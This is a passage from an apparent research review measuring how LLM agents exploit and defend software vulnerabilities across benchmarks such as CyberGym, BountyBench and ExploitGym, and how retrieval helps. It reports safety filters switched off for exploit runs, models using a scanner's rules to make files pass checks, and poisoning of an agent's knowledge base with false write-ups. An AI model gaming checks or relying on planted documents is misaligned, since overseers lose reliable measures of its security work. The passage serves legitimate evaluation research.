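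*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. All are memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. They come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of random inputs to find crashes. The agent has to produce an input that crashes the version with the flaw but not the repaired version. The test has four levels, which differ in how much information the agent gets about the vulnerability.

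| Level | What the agent receives | Comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code | Looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a short description of the flaw | Reading a public vulnerability record |
| 2 | Also a trace showing where the program crashed | Reading a detailed bug report |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | Studying a fix that many users have not installed |

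GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities at level 0 and 9.4% (141 of 1,507) at level 1, a gain of more than six standard errors. The crash trace and the patch each add information about where the flaw is, and Wang and colleagues report much higher success at levels 2 and 3 than at level 1.

Part of the gain at level 1 comes from the scoring. The level 1 description tells the agent which flaw counts, whereas an agent at level 0 gets no credit if it crashes the program through a different one. Level 0 scores therefore understate how well agents find vulnerabilities. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on the latest versions of 431 projects without giving them descriptions, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 found 25 previously unknown vulnerabilities between them.

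They also tested whether the models were remembering vulnerabilities from training, by comparing each model's success on vulnerabilities made public before its training data ended with its success on later ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the earlier vulnerabilities and 12.5% of the later ones, while GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% and 5.6%. None of the differences for the four models was statistically significant, but with only 142 later vulnerabilities, the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

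Those 142 vulnerabilities also give a rough measure of how much a description helps with flaws that GPT-4.1 cannot have seen. It reproduced five of them at level 0 and eight at level 1, a gain of about two percentage points. That gain is less than one standard error, so the data are consistent with no benefit and also with a benefit as large as the one in the full set.

The descriptions were probably better than most of what an agent would retrieve. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite the developers' notes on each fix and dropped vulnerabilities whose notes gave too little detail about the location or cause. In one successful run, the description named the faulty function, and the agent searched the source code for that name. Public records are often vaguer. *AutoEG* (2026) reports that CVE descriptions mainly summarise the affected component, versions and impact, and omit the exact conditions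 that trigger the flaw. An agent that finds the right CVE record may therefore know less than an agent at level 1.

### How current models compare

Models have since become much better at level 1. Anthropic reported scores of 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the *CyberGym* page of an online copy of its report on Mythos Preview. In August 2026 the security company TrendAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5% and Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%, with its own system more than 12 points higher. About 30% of that system's proofs of concept were produced without a language model.

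Differences between the top scores are weak evidence of which system is better. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by another security company, depthfirst, argues that a difference between 90% and 95% may come from tuning a system to the benchmark. On a related leaderboard run by Vals AI, which includes newer models such as GPT-6 Luna (76.25%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (74.58%), the models ranked 5th to 22nd are within six points of each other.

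Small models can use a description too. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) tested 12 configurations of models that fit on a single graphics card, using ten CyberGym tasks at level 1. Every configuration solved most of the six easier tasks. In nearly all the runs they examined, including failed ones, the agent named the vulnerable function and stated the right hypothesis about the flaw. Success depended on turning that hypothesis into an input that reached the faulty code, so a better description of the flaw would have added little for these agents.

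High scores at level 1 do not show how much the description contributes, since a strong model might find the flaw without it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring this on a defensive task. In one version, the agent gets an input that crashes the program, along with the crash log, and must write a patch. In the other, it gets only the project's code and must find a flaw, prove it with a crashing input and repair it. A patch counts only if the crash disappears and the project's own tests still pass.

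| Model | Patched a flaw it received | Found and patched a flaw | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.6% | 22.6% | 55.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% | 46.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% | 39.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% | 21.2 |

The first two models were tested on 615 vulnerabilities and the others on an enlarged set of 920. Unless the table lists a different budget, each agent could spend $10 per task. The newer models patched flaws about as well as the older ones but were much better at finding them, so the gap between the two skills shrank.

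A larger budget can partly make up for missing information. Removing the cost limit let Opus 4.6 keep looking for longer, which cut the gap from 46 points to 23. A crash report therefore helps most when a defender has a small budget or many programs to check.

The table understates how much the report helps a defender who needs one particular flaw repaired, such as an owner who has just heard of an attack on it. Agents that searched unaided got credit for fixing any flaw. GPT-5.4's patch also stopped the original crash in only 22.2% of tasks, though it was not looking for that flaw in particular.

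A crash log can also lead an agent to a superficial repair. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches added a check exactly where the program had crashed, without fixing the underlying defect. These patches passed the automatic tests and were counted as successes.

### One report for attack and repair

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents at attack and defence on the same flaws. It rebuilt 25 real systems containing 40 vulnerabilities. Companies had paid outsiders between $10 and $30,485 for reporting each one, a reward known as a bug bounty. Agents tried to detect a flaw first with no hint, then with the general class of weakness, and then with the title of the bounty report as well. When given the full report, they had to exploit that specific flaw. In a separate task, they had to patch it. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task.

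| Agent | Detected a flaw unaided | Exploited a given flaw | Patched a given flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent, GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
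| Custom agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| Custom agent, o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Without hints, the best agent detected flaws in five of the 40 tasks. Together, the eight agents detected flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, and this total rose to $18,705 when they were told the class of weakness. Both totals count a flaw once for each agent that found it, and a few large bounties could change them considerably.

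The class of weakness is an unusual hint because an agent without it could try every class in turn. The standard list has fewer than 1,000 classes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent could get better results by using more computing to work through it. A title that names the vulnerable feature is much harder to guess.

Given the same information about a flaw, agents exploited 32.5% to 67.5% of the vulnerabilities and patched 35% to 90%. One report can therefore be about equally useful to an attacker and a defender, though much depends on which agent uses it. In the exploit task, agents also received any details needed to carry out the attack and a program that checked whether it had succeeded, so a real attacker with only the report would have less to work with.

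The coding agents Codex CLI and Claude Code were far better at patching vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents' special tools for reading and editing files help with patching, but don't necessarily help with exploits and may make them needlessly complicated.

Two of the models ran in both a coding agent and a custom one, which allows a partial check of the explanation. Patching scores rose by 55 points when o3-high moved from the custom agent to Codex CLI, and by 27.5 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved to Claude Code. This fits the first half of the explanation well. The evidence for the second half is mixed, since the same moves lowered Claude's exploit score by ten points and raised o3-high's by ten. Refusals may also have lowered some attack scores. Codex CLI refused on safety grounds 14.1% of the time with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini, while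 the other agents rarely or never refused.

### Hints in attacks with many steps

In BountyBench, one flaw is enough for success, but intruders in a company network usually have to combine several. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of hints in these two situations. Its first set of tasks has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 web applications. The second has eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, where the agent tries to spread from an entry point.

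Each set has three levels of information. For a web application, the agent gets only the address, then the pages that contain vulnerabilities, then the type of each vulnerability. For a network, it gets the entry point, then a map of the network, then specific CVE numbers and details of other weaknesses, such as where to find leaked passwords.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, scored 16.1% on the web tasks at the lowest level and 33.0% at the highest. On the networks, its score rose from 31.7% to 46.3%. The gains are similar in percentage points, about 17 and 15, but the web score doubled while the network score rose by less than half. The network hints were much more detailed.

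The difference is clearer at the middle level, where telling agents which web pages were vulnerable raised success by up to 21.8 points, while the network map gave several agents little benefit. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent with a map still has to match the hints to particular machines, get into the inner parts of the network and link the steps together.

A simple calculation shows why a hint about one step is worth less in a longer attack. Suppose it raises the chance of completing that step from 50% to 90%. If the attack has no other steps, success rises by 40 points. If it has three more, each with a 70% chance, overall success rises only from about 17% to 31%, or 14 points. (These numbers are invented, and they treat the steps as independent.)

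In one network that no agent completed, the login details needed to reach the next system were in a company wiki. Agents took control of the wiki but did not search it thoroughly. A public knowledge base of CVE records and write-ups could not have contained those details, so an agent inside a network has to retrieve information from what it finds there.

On AgentCyberRange's web tasks, adding the type of vulnerability helped less, and less consistently, than naming the page. In BountyBench, by contrast, telling agents the class of weakness nearly doubled the value of the flaws they found. The results probably differ because how much a document helps depends on what the agent already knows. Agents in BountyBench had the source code and received the class first, whereas those in AgentCyberRange had no source code and already knew which page to attack.

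### Patches as information for attackers

Even if a software company describes a vulnerability vaguely, repairing it changes the program, and anyone can look for that change by comparing the old and new versions. Attackers have done this by hand for decades, which is why CyberGym includes the patch at level 3. Its patches are easy to read, with a median of seven changed lines in a single file.

Most users receive updates as compiled programs, or binaries, without readable source code. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can also learn from these. Each of its 100 tasks supplies the vulnerable and repaired binaries, stripped of names and other labels that would help a reader, with no source code or description. The median task had about 1,000 changed lines in the original source, so the agent had to pick out the security fix from many other differences.

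| Agent | Produced a crashing input | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% |

Wijayadi and colleagues ran Codex on 20 of the tasks with and without the patched binary. Having the patched binary raised the share of tasks in which Codex reproduced the crash from 55% to 90%, and the share in which it completed an exploit from 10% to 25%. The first gain is about 2.7 standard errors, but the second is only three extra exploits and could easily be chance. Text descriptions did not reliably help, which suggests that the two versions of the program already contained most of the information a description would add.

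When the patch helped, it either led the agent straight to the flaw or showed that the agent's first idea was unsuitable, so the agent turned to a different vulnerability in the old version.

A patch protects defenders only once they install it, but attackers can study it from the day of release. The laboratory result implies that withholding the description of a flaw gives little protection if the update is public and an agent can read it. Measuring how soon attacks follow in practice would require records of real incidents.

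### From a crash to a working attack

Most scores for CyberGym and its successors count crashes. A crash proves that a flaw exists and may stop a program, but an attacker usually wants to run code or read protected data. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the source code, a description and an input that already triggers the flaw, which agents in CyberGym have to produce themselves. The agent must then gain unauthorised control. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system.

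On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 in 120 (13%), with a limit of two hours per task. Mythos Preview had scored 83% on CyberGym. The two scores are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, but many of the ordinary programs in ExploitGym come from CyberGym, and Mythos Preview exploited only 107 of the 520 flaws in those programs (21%). Some of the flaws may not be exploitable, so the highest possible score is unknown.

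The agents achieved these results with standard protections switched off, such as the random placement of a program's data in memory. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues reran the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 and GPT-5.5 in 21. The main runs also used special research access without the companies' safety filters. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task.

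Fang and colleagues found in 2024 that locating a flaw was harder than exploiting it. For memory flaws in 2026, exploitation is the harder step. GPT-5.6 reproduced 88% of the flaws in CyberBinGym and exploited 20%, and the agents in ExploitGym mostly failed even though they were given the flaw at the start. More detailed vulnerability records would probably help them little, because the agents struggle with exploitation, which the records don't cover. Write-ups of how someone exploited a similar flaw might help more, though ExploitGym does not test this.

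The strongest agents also often succeeded without using the flaw they had been given. GPT-5.5 captured the protected string in 210 tasks but used the intended vulnerability in only 120. It got in by another route in the other 90, and Mythos Preview did the same in 69. Most often, the agents had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one described to them. Patching only the described flaw would not have stopped these attacks.

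## Tests of retrieval in defensive work

Researchers have run fewer controlled tests of retrieval on defending agents than on attacking ones. Most of the defensive tests score a piece of writing or a scanning program's verdict, because it is hard to measure an attack that did not happen. Retrieval usually helps a little on those measures. But in the test with the largest effect, adding security documentation cut the share of fully repaired configuration files from 88% to 65%.

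### Classifying and explaining attacks

Intrusion detection systems, which watch network traffic for signs of attack, can raise hundreds of thousands of alerts an hour in a large company. In *CyberRAG*, Blefari, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) built an agent that identifies the type of attack in a suspicious input sent to a website and writes a report for the analyst. For each of three common web attacks, a small classifier estimates how likely the input is to be that attack. A language model then retrieves passages from web-security tutorials and decides whether to accept the attack type rated most likely.

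The most confident classifier alone was right 84.75% of the time, compared with 94.92% for the version with the retrieval step. That step adds both the documents and a language model that looks at the input again along with all three estimates, so the model might have caught many of the same false alarms without the documents. The sample may also be small, since the percentages match 50 and 56 correct answers out of 59, although they would fit many larger test sets too.

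A system that is highly accurate on a prepared test set can still produce too many false alarms to be useful. If a company gets 100,000 alerts in an hour and 100 of them are real attacks, a system that correctly classifies 95% of the attacks and 95% of the harmless alerts will catch 95 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms.

Blefari and colleagues also had five small models write the explanations with and without retrieved passages. Another language model rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for completeness, accuracy and grounding. All five models scored higher with retrieval, and the best reached 4.9.

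Such ratings measure how convincing an explanation is to a language model. They are based only on text, so they don't show whether the attack succeeded or what it damaged. One of the criteria, grounding, favours explanations that draw on sources, and only one of the two versions had sources. A fluent explanation could do more harm than none if the system has misclassified the attack, but the ratings don't cover this case because the models in the main evaluation of explanations received the correct attack type in advance.

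Blefari and colleagues print a sample report whose conclusion is stronger than its evidence. The report concludes that the input strongly matches known signatures of a database attack, but its summary lists no database keywords and a low syntax match. Tests with human analysts would be more informative. The introduction to *CyberRAG* mentions a user study and a pilot deployment that cut the time for sorting alerts by about 45%, but the results section describes neither.

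### Questions about new vulnerabilities

In the true-or-false test by Borah and colleagues, described earlier, the best automatic search of CVE entries raised the small model's score by more than 13 points. Their results also help separate search failures from reading failures.

The earlier search must often have missed entries that were in the store, because favouring passages with the exact CVE number raised the score although the store had not changed. Borah and colleagues cite previous work that describes the same fault.

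In the one error that Borah and colleagues analyse in detail, however, the search had worked. The model had to judge whether a certain flaw affected Firefox for iOS before version 126, and the retrieved entry named Focus for iOS before version 126. The model answered "false". They count this as a mistake and attribute it to badly formatted text and the word "Focus". But Mozilla publishes Focus and Firefox as separate apps, so the model's answer looks defensible. An administrator deciding which phones to update needs this distinction, but when a model makes it, true-or-false scoring can count it as an error.

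Retrieval helped less on a second set of 103 multiple-choice questions, which covered general types of weakness instead of individual flaws. The model got 88 right without retrieval, 89 with ordinary vector search and 95 when the system also searched by keyword. Borah and colleagues suggest that much of this material was already in the model's training data.

The randomness of the model's word choice affected scores as much as some of the improvements in search did. On the questions about CVE entries, the best system scored 76.3% with almost no randomness and 67.2% at the most random setting tested.

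### Investigating logs

After judging an alert to be serious, an analyst checks the logs, the records that computers keep of logins and other events. *AgCyRAG*, by Kurniawan, Ardian and colleagues, describes a group of agents that use graph-based retrieval on two stores, one holding log entries from a synthetic dataset and the other holding public security knowledge, including CVE entries and MITRE ATT&CK. The evaluation consists of three worked examples, with no scores and no comparison with a version without retrieval, so it cannot show how much retrieval helped.

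Two of the examples, both about a user called Daryl on the same mail server, contradict each other. Asked what Daryl had done, the system answered that he had twice failed to log in and that the logs gave no time for a successful login, so he may never have got in. Asked about suspicious activity, it answered that repeated failures had been followed by a successful login, a pattern typical of password guessing.

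The log graph had returned a record of a successful login in both cases, but the first answer did not use it. The second answer did, but it assumed that the login came after the failures, which the record could not show because it had no timestamp. If Daryl had logged in before the failures, the events would be much less alarming. Someone judging the writing would probably prefer the second answer, which connects the events to named attack methods and recommends countermeasures. Kurniawan and colleagues write that retrieval and a self-checking step eliminated invented statements in their experiments, though they still want a human analyst to validate the results.

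### Planning the response to an incident

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) reports the clearest ablation of retrieval in a defensive task. The system picks out host names, vulnerability numbers and similar clues from an incident's logs, looks them up in a public service for sharing threat information, and adds the results to the logs. A fairly small model, fine-tuned on 68,000 incidents, then proposes three possible actions, simulates where each would lead, and picks the one with the shortest predicted recovery time.

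In one example, an attacker uses a flaw disclosed after the model was trained. The model can suggest only isolating the machine if it has just the logs, but it can suggest measures specific to the flaw if it also has the flaw's public record.

Hammar and colleagues describe progress after *t* actions with six entries, each of which is 0 until that part of the work is complete and 1 afterwards:

$$s_t=(\text{containment},\ \text{assessment},\ \text{evidence},\ \text{eviction},\ \text{hardening},\ \text{restoration})$$

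The recovery time is the number of actions until all six are complete:

$$T=\min\{t>0 : s_t=(1,1,1,1,1,1)\}$$

An action with unnecessary steps counts as two. For one ransomware infection, the reference plan has six actions, from disconnecting the server to restoring its data, so the best possible score is 6. The test used logs from 25 incidents in four published datasets, and five false alarms.

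| Version | Recovery time | Ineffective actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 13.46 | 8.40% | 3.00% |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 9.58% | 4.13% |
| Without planning | 20.87 | 15.91% | 7.75% |
| Without the further training | 25.68 | 20.48% | 12.64% |

Retrieval shortened recovery by 1.2 steps, or about 8%, with gains of 1.0 to 1.8 steps across the four datasets. Over five runs of each version, the difference in recovery time was about 1.8 standard errors, and the difference in failed recoveries was about 4 standard errors. These standard errors cover only variation between runs on the same incidents, so they give little idea of how retrieval would perform on other incidents.

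Planning and further training mattered several times as much as retrieval. One possible reason is that the model may have already learned about such attacks in training, since two of the datasets date from 2014 and 2017. Retrieval would then have had little to add. Incidents newer than the model would test retrieval more fairly.

*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) also found that access to documents did not make up for a lack of specialised training. Leading general-purpose models with an up-to-date security knowledge base still produced slower recovery plans than an agent trained for the task. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged which steps were superfluous.

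Both studies scored written recovery plans against reference answers without carrying them out. A plan may therefore lose points for removing an intruder in a way the reference answer does not include, or match the answer and still fail on a real network. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) describes a better measure, in which the agent carried out its actions in a digital twin, a working copy of the network. The agent fully recovered about 90% of incidents in each of three attack scenarios. That rate is for the whole system, so it does not show how much any retrieval contributed.

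The times measured in these tests, such as the recovery times in the digital-twin study, also exclude the time an agent spends planning. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* took an average of 20 minutes to produce a plan of five actions. Hammar and colleagues point out that a delay of a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread.

### Applying hardening guides

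A hardening guide should be ideal for a defending agent because it lists what to change. Two of the best-known sets of these guides are the CIS Benchmarks, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and the STIGs, which the US Defense Information Systems Agency issues for military systems.

Ye, Le and Babar (2025) come closest to a controlled test of such guidance in *LLMSecConfig*. They collected 1,000 configuration files from popular projects for Kubernetes, software that runs and coordinates programs across many machines. Each file failed at least one check by Checkov, a security scanner. Mistral Large 2, a model from 2024, had up to five attempts to repair each file. It always received the scanner's report, and Ye and colleagues varied the other information it was given.

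| Information for the model | Files that passed every check | Reduction in problems | New problems per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner's report | 88.0% | 99.3% | 0 |
| Report and documentation | 65.2% | 96.8% | 0.003 |
| Report and source code of the check | 90.3% | 99.5% | 0.013 |
| All three | 94.3% | 98.6% | 0.024 |

The documentation comes from the maker of a commercial security product. It explains the risk behind each check and recommends a fix, with an example. Adding it to the scanner's report lowered the pass rate by 23 points, more than 12 standard errors. Poor search is an unlikely cause, because the system fetched each page by the number of the failed check. Ye and colleagues think the long pages added noise. Yet when the model also had the check's source code, adding the same pages raised the pass rate from 90.3% to 94.3%, so the documentation's effect depended on what else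 the model was given.

The retrieved source code contains the rules the scanner uses to judge the result, so a model can use them to produce a result that passes. This is useful to a company that has to satisfy an auditor, but it makes the pass rate a weaker sign of security.

Which combination of sources performs best also depends on the measure. All three together gave the highest pass rate, but the scanner's report alone removed a slightly larger share of the problems and introduced no new ones. Ye and colleagues say the repairs preserve how the programs operate, but they tested only whether the files had valid syntax and passed the scanner's checks. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) uses much the same standard for a corrected file.

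A repair can also undo earlier security work. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined 5,968 series of repairs to files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud systems from written descriptions. In each series, a model wrote a file and then revised it up to five times in response to error messages. In some versions of the setup, the model retrieved passages from CIS documentation and technical references. Agyekum and Santos counted how often a CIS Benchmark check passed before a revision and failed after it.

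Retrieval looks harmful under one counting rule and beneficial under another. The looser rule counts a check as lost even if it fails for one part of the system and still passes for another. Under this rule, 17.7% of the series with retrieval lost at least one check, compared with 11.4% of those without it. The strict rule counts a check as lost only if it fails everywhere it applies. Under this rule, none of the 2,226 series with retrieval lost a check, while 194 of the 3,742 without it did (5.2%).

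Agyekum and Santos consider the strict count more defensible and recommend retrieval where individual protections matter most. But the strict count misses real damage. If a company has two storage areas and a revision removes the encryption from one, the strict count is zero. Retrieval also tended to produce files with more parts, which alone may have made a revision less likely to remove a protection from all of them.

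The paper acknowledges a second weakness in the comparison. The versions with retrieval also used different instructions, and for the versions without it, the records do not show which of two models wrote each file. The missing records matter because, with retrieval and under the looser rule, one model lost a check in 3.4% of its series and the other in 37.8%.

*SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test of agents applying STIGs, though it has no comparison. The agents work on Linux virtual machines. A scanner lists where the machine departs from the guide, and an agent reads the description and recommendation for each finding and proposes a fix. Two other agents review the proposal, the first agent applies it, and the scanner checks again. The best of six models fixed 110 of the 150 findings it processed on the largest machine, or 73%. On the smallest machine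 no model fixed more than 36%, perhaps because larger machines have more easy findings, such as wrong file permissions.

The largest machine started with about 250 findings, so 110 fixes is closer to 44% of the original list. Every version had the guide's text, so the trial cannot show what the text added. Hamara and colleagues suspect that skill in using tools to inspect the machine mattered more than what a model had learned in training. They did not attack the machines afterwards. A reviewing agent considered the risk to running services, but they do not report whether those services still worked.

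Existing studies show that agents can satisfy many of a scanner's rules, but it is still unknown whether giving them a hardening guide makes the resulting systems safer. No published experiment appears to have had agents harden the same systems with and without a guide, then measured both how well the systems resisted attack and whether they still worked normally.

### A flag against an event that does not happen

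An attacking agent in a CTF challenge either returns the hidden string or doesn't. Milner and colleagues showed that some agents find the string without a real exploit, but a reviewer can trace that in the records. Successful defence produces no comparable result to check. If 5% of ordinary machines suffered a break-in each year and a hardening guide halved that rate, an experimenter would have to watch about 460 machines with the guide and 460 without it for a year before the expected difference reached two standard errors.

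Researchers therefore score what they can see at once, such as an explanation, a plan or a clean scan. These proxies tend to make defenders look more capable than attackers because they give credit for understanding. In Peng and colleagues' known-CVE challenge, agents named the right vulnerability in 25 of 30 attempts but broke in only eight times. Their success rate as attackers was 27%, but they would have scored 83% if judged on identifying the threat, as in much defensive work.

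Text scores can also exaggerate the benefit of retrieval for defenders, because retrieved passages supply the terms, references and recommendations that a judge looks for, whether or not they suit the case. An attacking agent gets no marks for quoting a relevant write-up. Text scores can instead understate the benefit when they are already near the top of the scale, since a rating of 4.8 out of 5 leaves almost no room for improvement.

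Average scores can also be misleading. An agent that gets each setting right 98% of the time will secure all 50 settings on a server only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent, and an attacker may need only one wrong setting. In the Kubernetes test, documentation made the reduction in problems less than three points smaller, but it cut the share of clean files, those with no scanner findings, by 23 points. Requiring a clean file is sometimes too strict, because many scanner findings pose little danger. A fair score would weight each weakness by how much it helps an intruder, which none of these tests does.

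The gain of around 20 points in exploitation that Yu and colleagues measured is not directly comparable with the 8% shorter recovery that Hammar and colleagues measured, so the two results do not show that retrieval favours attackers. The first is based on the share of systems broken into and the second on the number of planned actions. Yu and colleagues also used a knowledge base that closely matched their targets, while Hammar and colleagues used a general service.

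Patching tests such as BountyBench come closer to a common scale, because a patch has to stop a specific attack. Tests of whole systems could follow Locked Shields, a NATO-run exercise in which human teams each defend more than 140 machines against live opponents. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) explains that teams score points for resisting attacks, reporting incidents and keeping services available. Scoring availability matters because a team could otherwise stop every attack by switching everything off.

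The same idea would work for testing retrieval without a live contest. An experimenter could have an agent harden some copies of a system with a guide and others without one, send the same attacking agent against each copy, and check that ordinary users can still do their work. Retrieval's effect on defence would then be measured the same way as its effect on attack, by the share of break-ins that succeed.

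### Knowledge that only the defender has

Attackers can also read all the public documents used in the tests above. A company has further information that outsiders normally lack: the source code of its own programs, a list of its machines and what runs on them, its logs, and records of past incidents. With the list of machines, a defender reading a public CVE entry can tell, for example, that four particular servers need updating, while an attacker with the same entry has to search for them.

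The advantage is limited because open-source code is public and many companies' asset lists are out of date. An intruder who gets inside can also read internal documents, such as the company wiki containing login details in AgentCyberRange.

Developers have begun to build agents around such information. *KubeGuard* (2025) uses the configuration files and logs of a running Kubernetes system to harden it. The logs show which permissions each program uses, so an agent can remove the rest. *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?* (2026) adds a live map of which services call which others. It treats the map as a separate kind of input from a hardening guide, since no guide would include the fact that shutting off one connection will break the payment system. *ReCon* (2026) compares ways of searching an organisation's security policies to find where they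 fall short of an international standard, and scores the answers against the consensus of human experts.

There is little direct evidence of the value of private knowledge, because most studies supply it to every version of the system they test. Hammar and colleagues gave their system the logs and a description of the network both with and without retrieval. Ye and colleagues always included the scanner's report on the file. Their results are still weak evidence that private knowledge helps, because that report, which is specific to the defender's own file, was enough for an 88% pass rate, and adding general documentation made the results worse. A proper test would remove the specific information and keep the general information.

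The best controlled comparison so far is in the patching tests of CyberGym-E2E. Agents given a crash report from the defender's own program succeeded much more often, but largely because they did not have to search for the flaw. Researchers have not run a similar comparison for asset lists or past incidents.

A company may not want to send private knowledge, such as its logs, to an outside AI provider. Dijk and colleagues describe a log-analysis tool that runs its language model locally for this reason. Running locally restricts the choice of models, but perhaps not severely for routine work. A company can download and run gpt-oss-120b, the model that fixed 73% of the processed findings in the STIG trial.

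## Tests with false documents in the knowledge base

An agent that searches public documents may retrieve false ones, because anyone can publish a blog post, a write-up or a code repository, and an ordinary search does not check whether its results are true. Someone can therefore try to mislead the agent by publishing a false document where it searches, without needing access to the agent itself.

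Attackers and defenders both run this risk because they search many of the same sources. Suppose someone falsely claims in a published write-up that nobody can exploit a certain flaw. A criminal's agent that relies on the write-up gives up on a vulnerable server, which benefits the server's owner. But if a penetration tester's agent relies on it, the tester reports the server as safe and the flaw stays open.

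The misleading documents that Peng and colleagues described were mostly accurate but did not fit the target, so a better search would have helped. When the knowledge base contains false documents, a better search can make things worse because it more reliably finds a false document that closely matches.

### An agent with false write-ups

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested an attacking agent that could search 8,651 security write-ups. They wrote more write-ups that were false, each centred on one untrue claim about the software under attack, and recorded whether the agent's plan came to depend on that claim. Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. They repeated some on OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

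The targets included 11 CTF challenges from Dreamhack, a training site whose challenges have many write-ups in Korean but few in English. In some tests the agent received the false write-up directly, as in oracle retrieval. In others it had to search for the write-up, and Park and colleagues removed correct write-ups where necessary so that nothing in the knowledge base contradicted the false one.

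Without a competing source, the agents accepted the false claim in every case that Park and colleagues list, which covers five challenges for Claude and nine each for GPT-5.3 and Gemini. In four of the nine challenges, the agent dismissed a real flaw. In three, it pursued an attack that could not work, and in two, it identified the right kind of flaw but attacked it in the wrong way.

Agents rejected some other false claims, even when they received the false document directly. In tests where agents had to search, those that avoided the false claim had often read the document first and then found evidence against it.

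### Three classes of claim

Park and colleagues explain these differences by the evidence an agent has for testing a claim. They sort each claim *c* according to *S*, the code and other files the agent can inspect, and *K*, the knowledge in the model's weights:

$$\text{class}(c)=\begin{cases}\text{code-verifiable} & \text{if } S \text{ settles } c\\ \text{knowledge-verifiable} & \text{if } S \text{ does not settle } c \text{ but } K \text{ does}\\ \text{runtime-dependent} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

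| Class | Invented example of a claim | How to check it | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | This shop's login page limits password attempts | Read the shop's code | Agents almost always rejected false claims |
| Knowledge-verifiable | A famous library dropped a feature years ago | Recall the library's history | Newer models rejected some claims that older ones accepted |
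| Runtime-dependent | One version of a database ignores a setting under heavy load | Run that version | Agents almost always accepted false claims |

The researchers then tried false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 rejected all three claims about well-documented flaws, including Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component. It accepted seven of eight claims about 2025 flaws that became public after its training data ended.

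An earlier model accepted the eighth claim, which was about the database Redis, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specifics of how Redis confines the scripts it runs. A model may therefore be able to use its knowledge of a product to judge a claim about a flaw it has never encountered.

### How well the classes explain the results

Eleven vulnerabilities are few, but the contrast between old and new flaws is unlikely to be chance. Opus 4.6 rejected four claims in total. If the age of a flaw made no difference, the probability that all three well-documented flaws would be among those four is

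$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}}{\binom{11}{3}}=\frac{4}{165}\approx 2.4\%$$

The exact acceptance rate is much less certain. If the true rate for runtime-dependent claims were 65%, seven acceptances out of seven would still happen about 5% of the time. Park and colleagues do not state how many times they ran each case, so a reported rate of 100% may come from a single run.

The evidence for the three classes is weaker than the evidence for the effect of age. Park and colleagues assigned the real vulnerabilities to classes partly based on the outcomes. They count the Redis claim as knowledge-verifiable for Opus 4.6, which rejected it. If Opus 4.6 had accepted the claim, it would have counted as runtime-dependent, and the theory would have fitted equally well. The runtime-dependent class is also defined as whatever the agent cannot settle from code or knowledge, so the finding that agents fail to reject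 such claims nearly repeats the definition.

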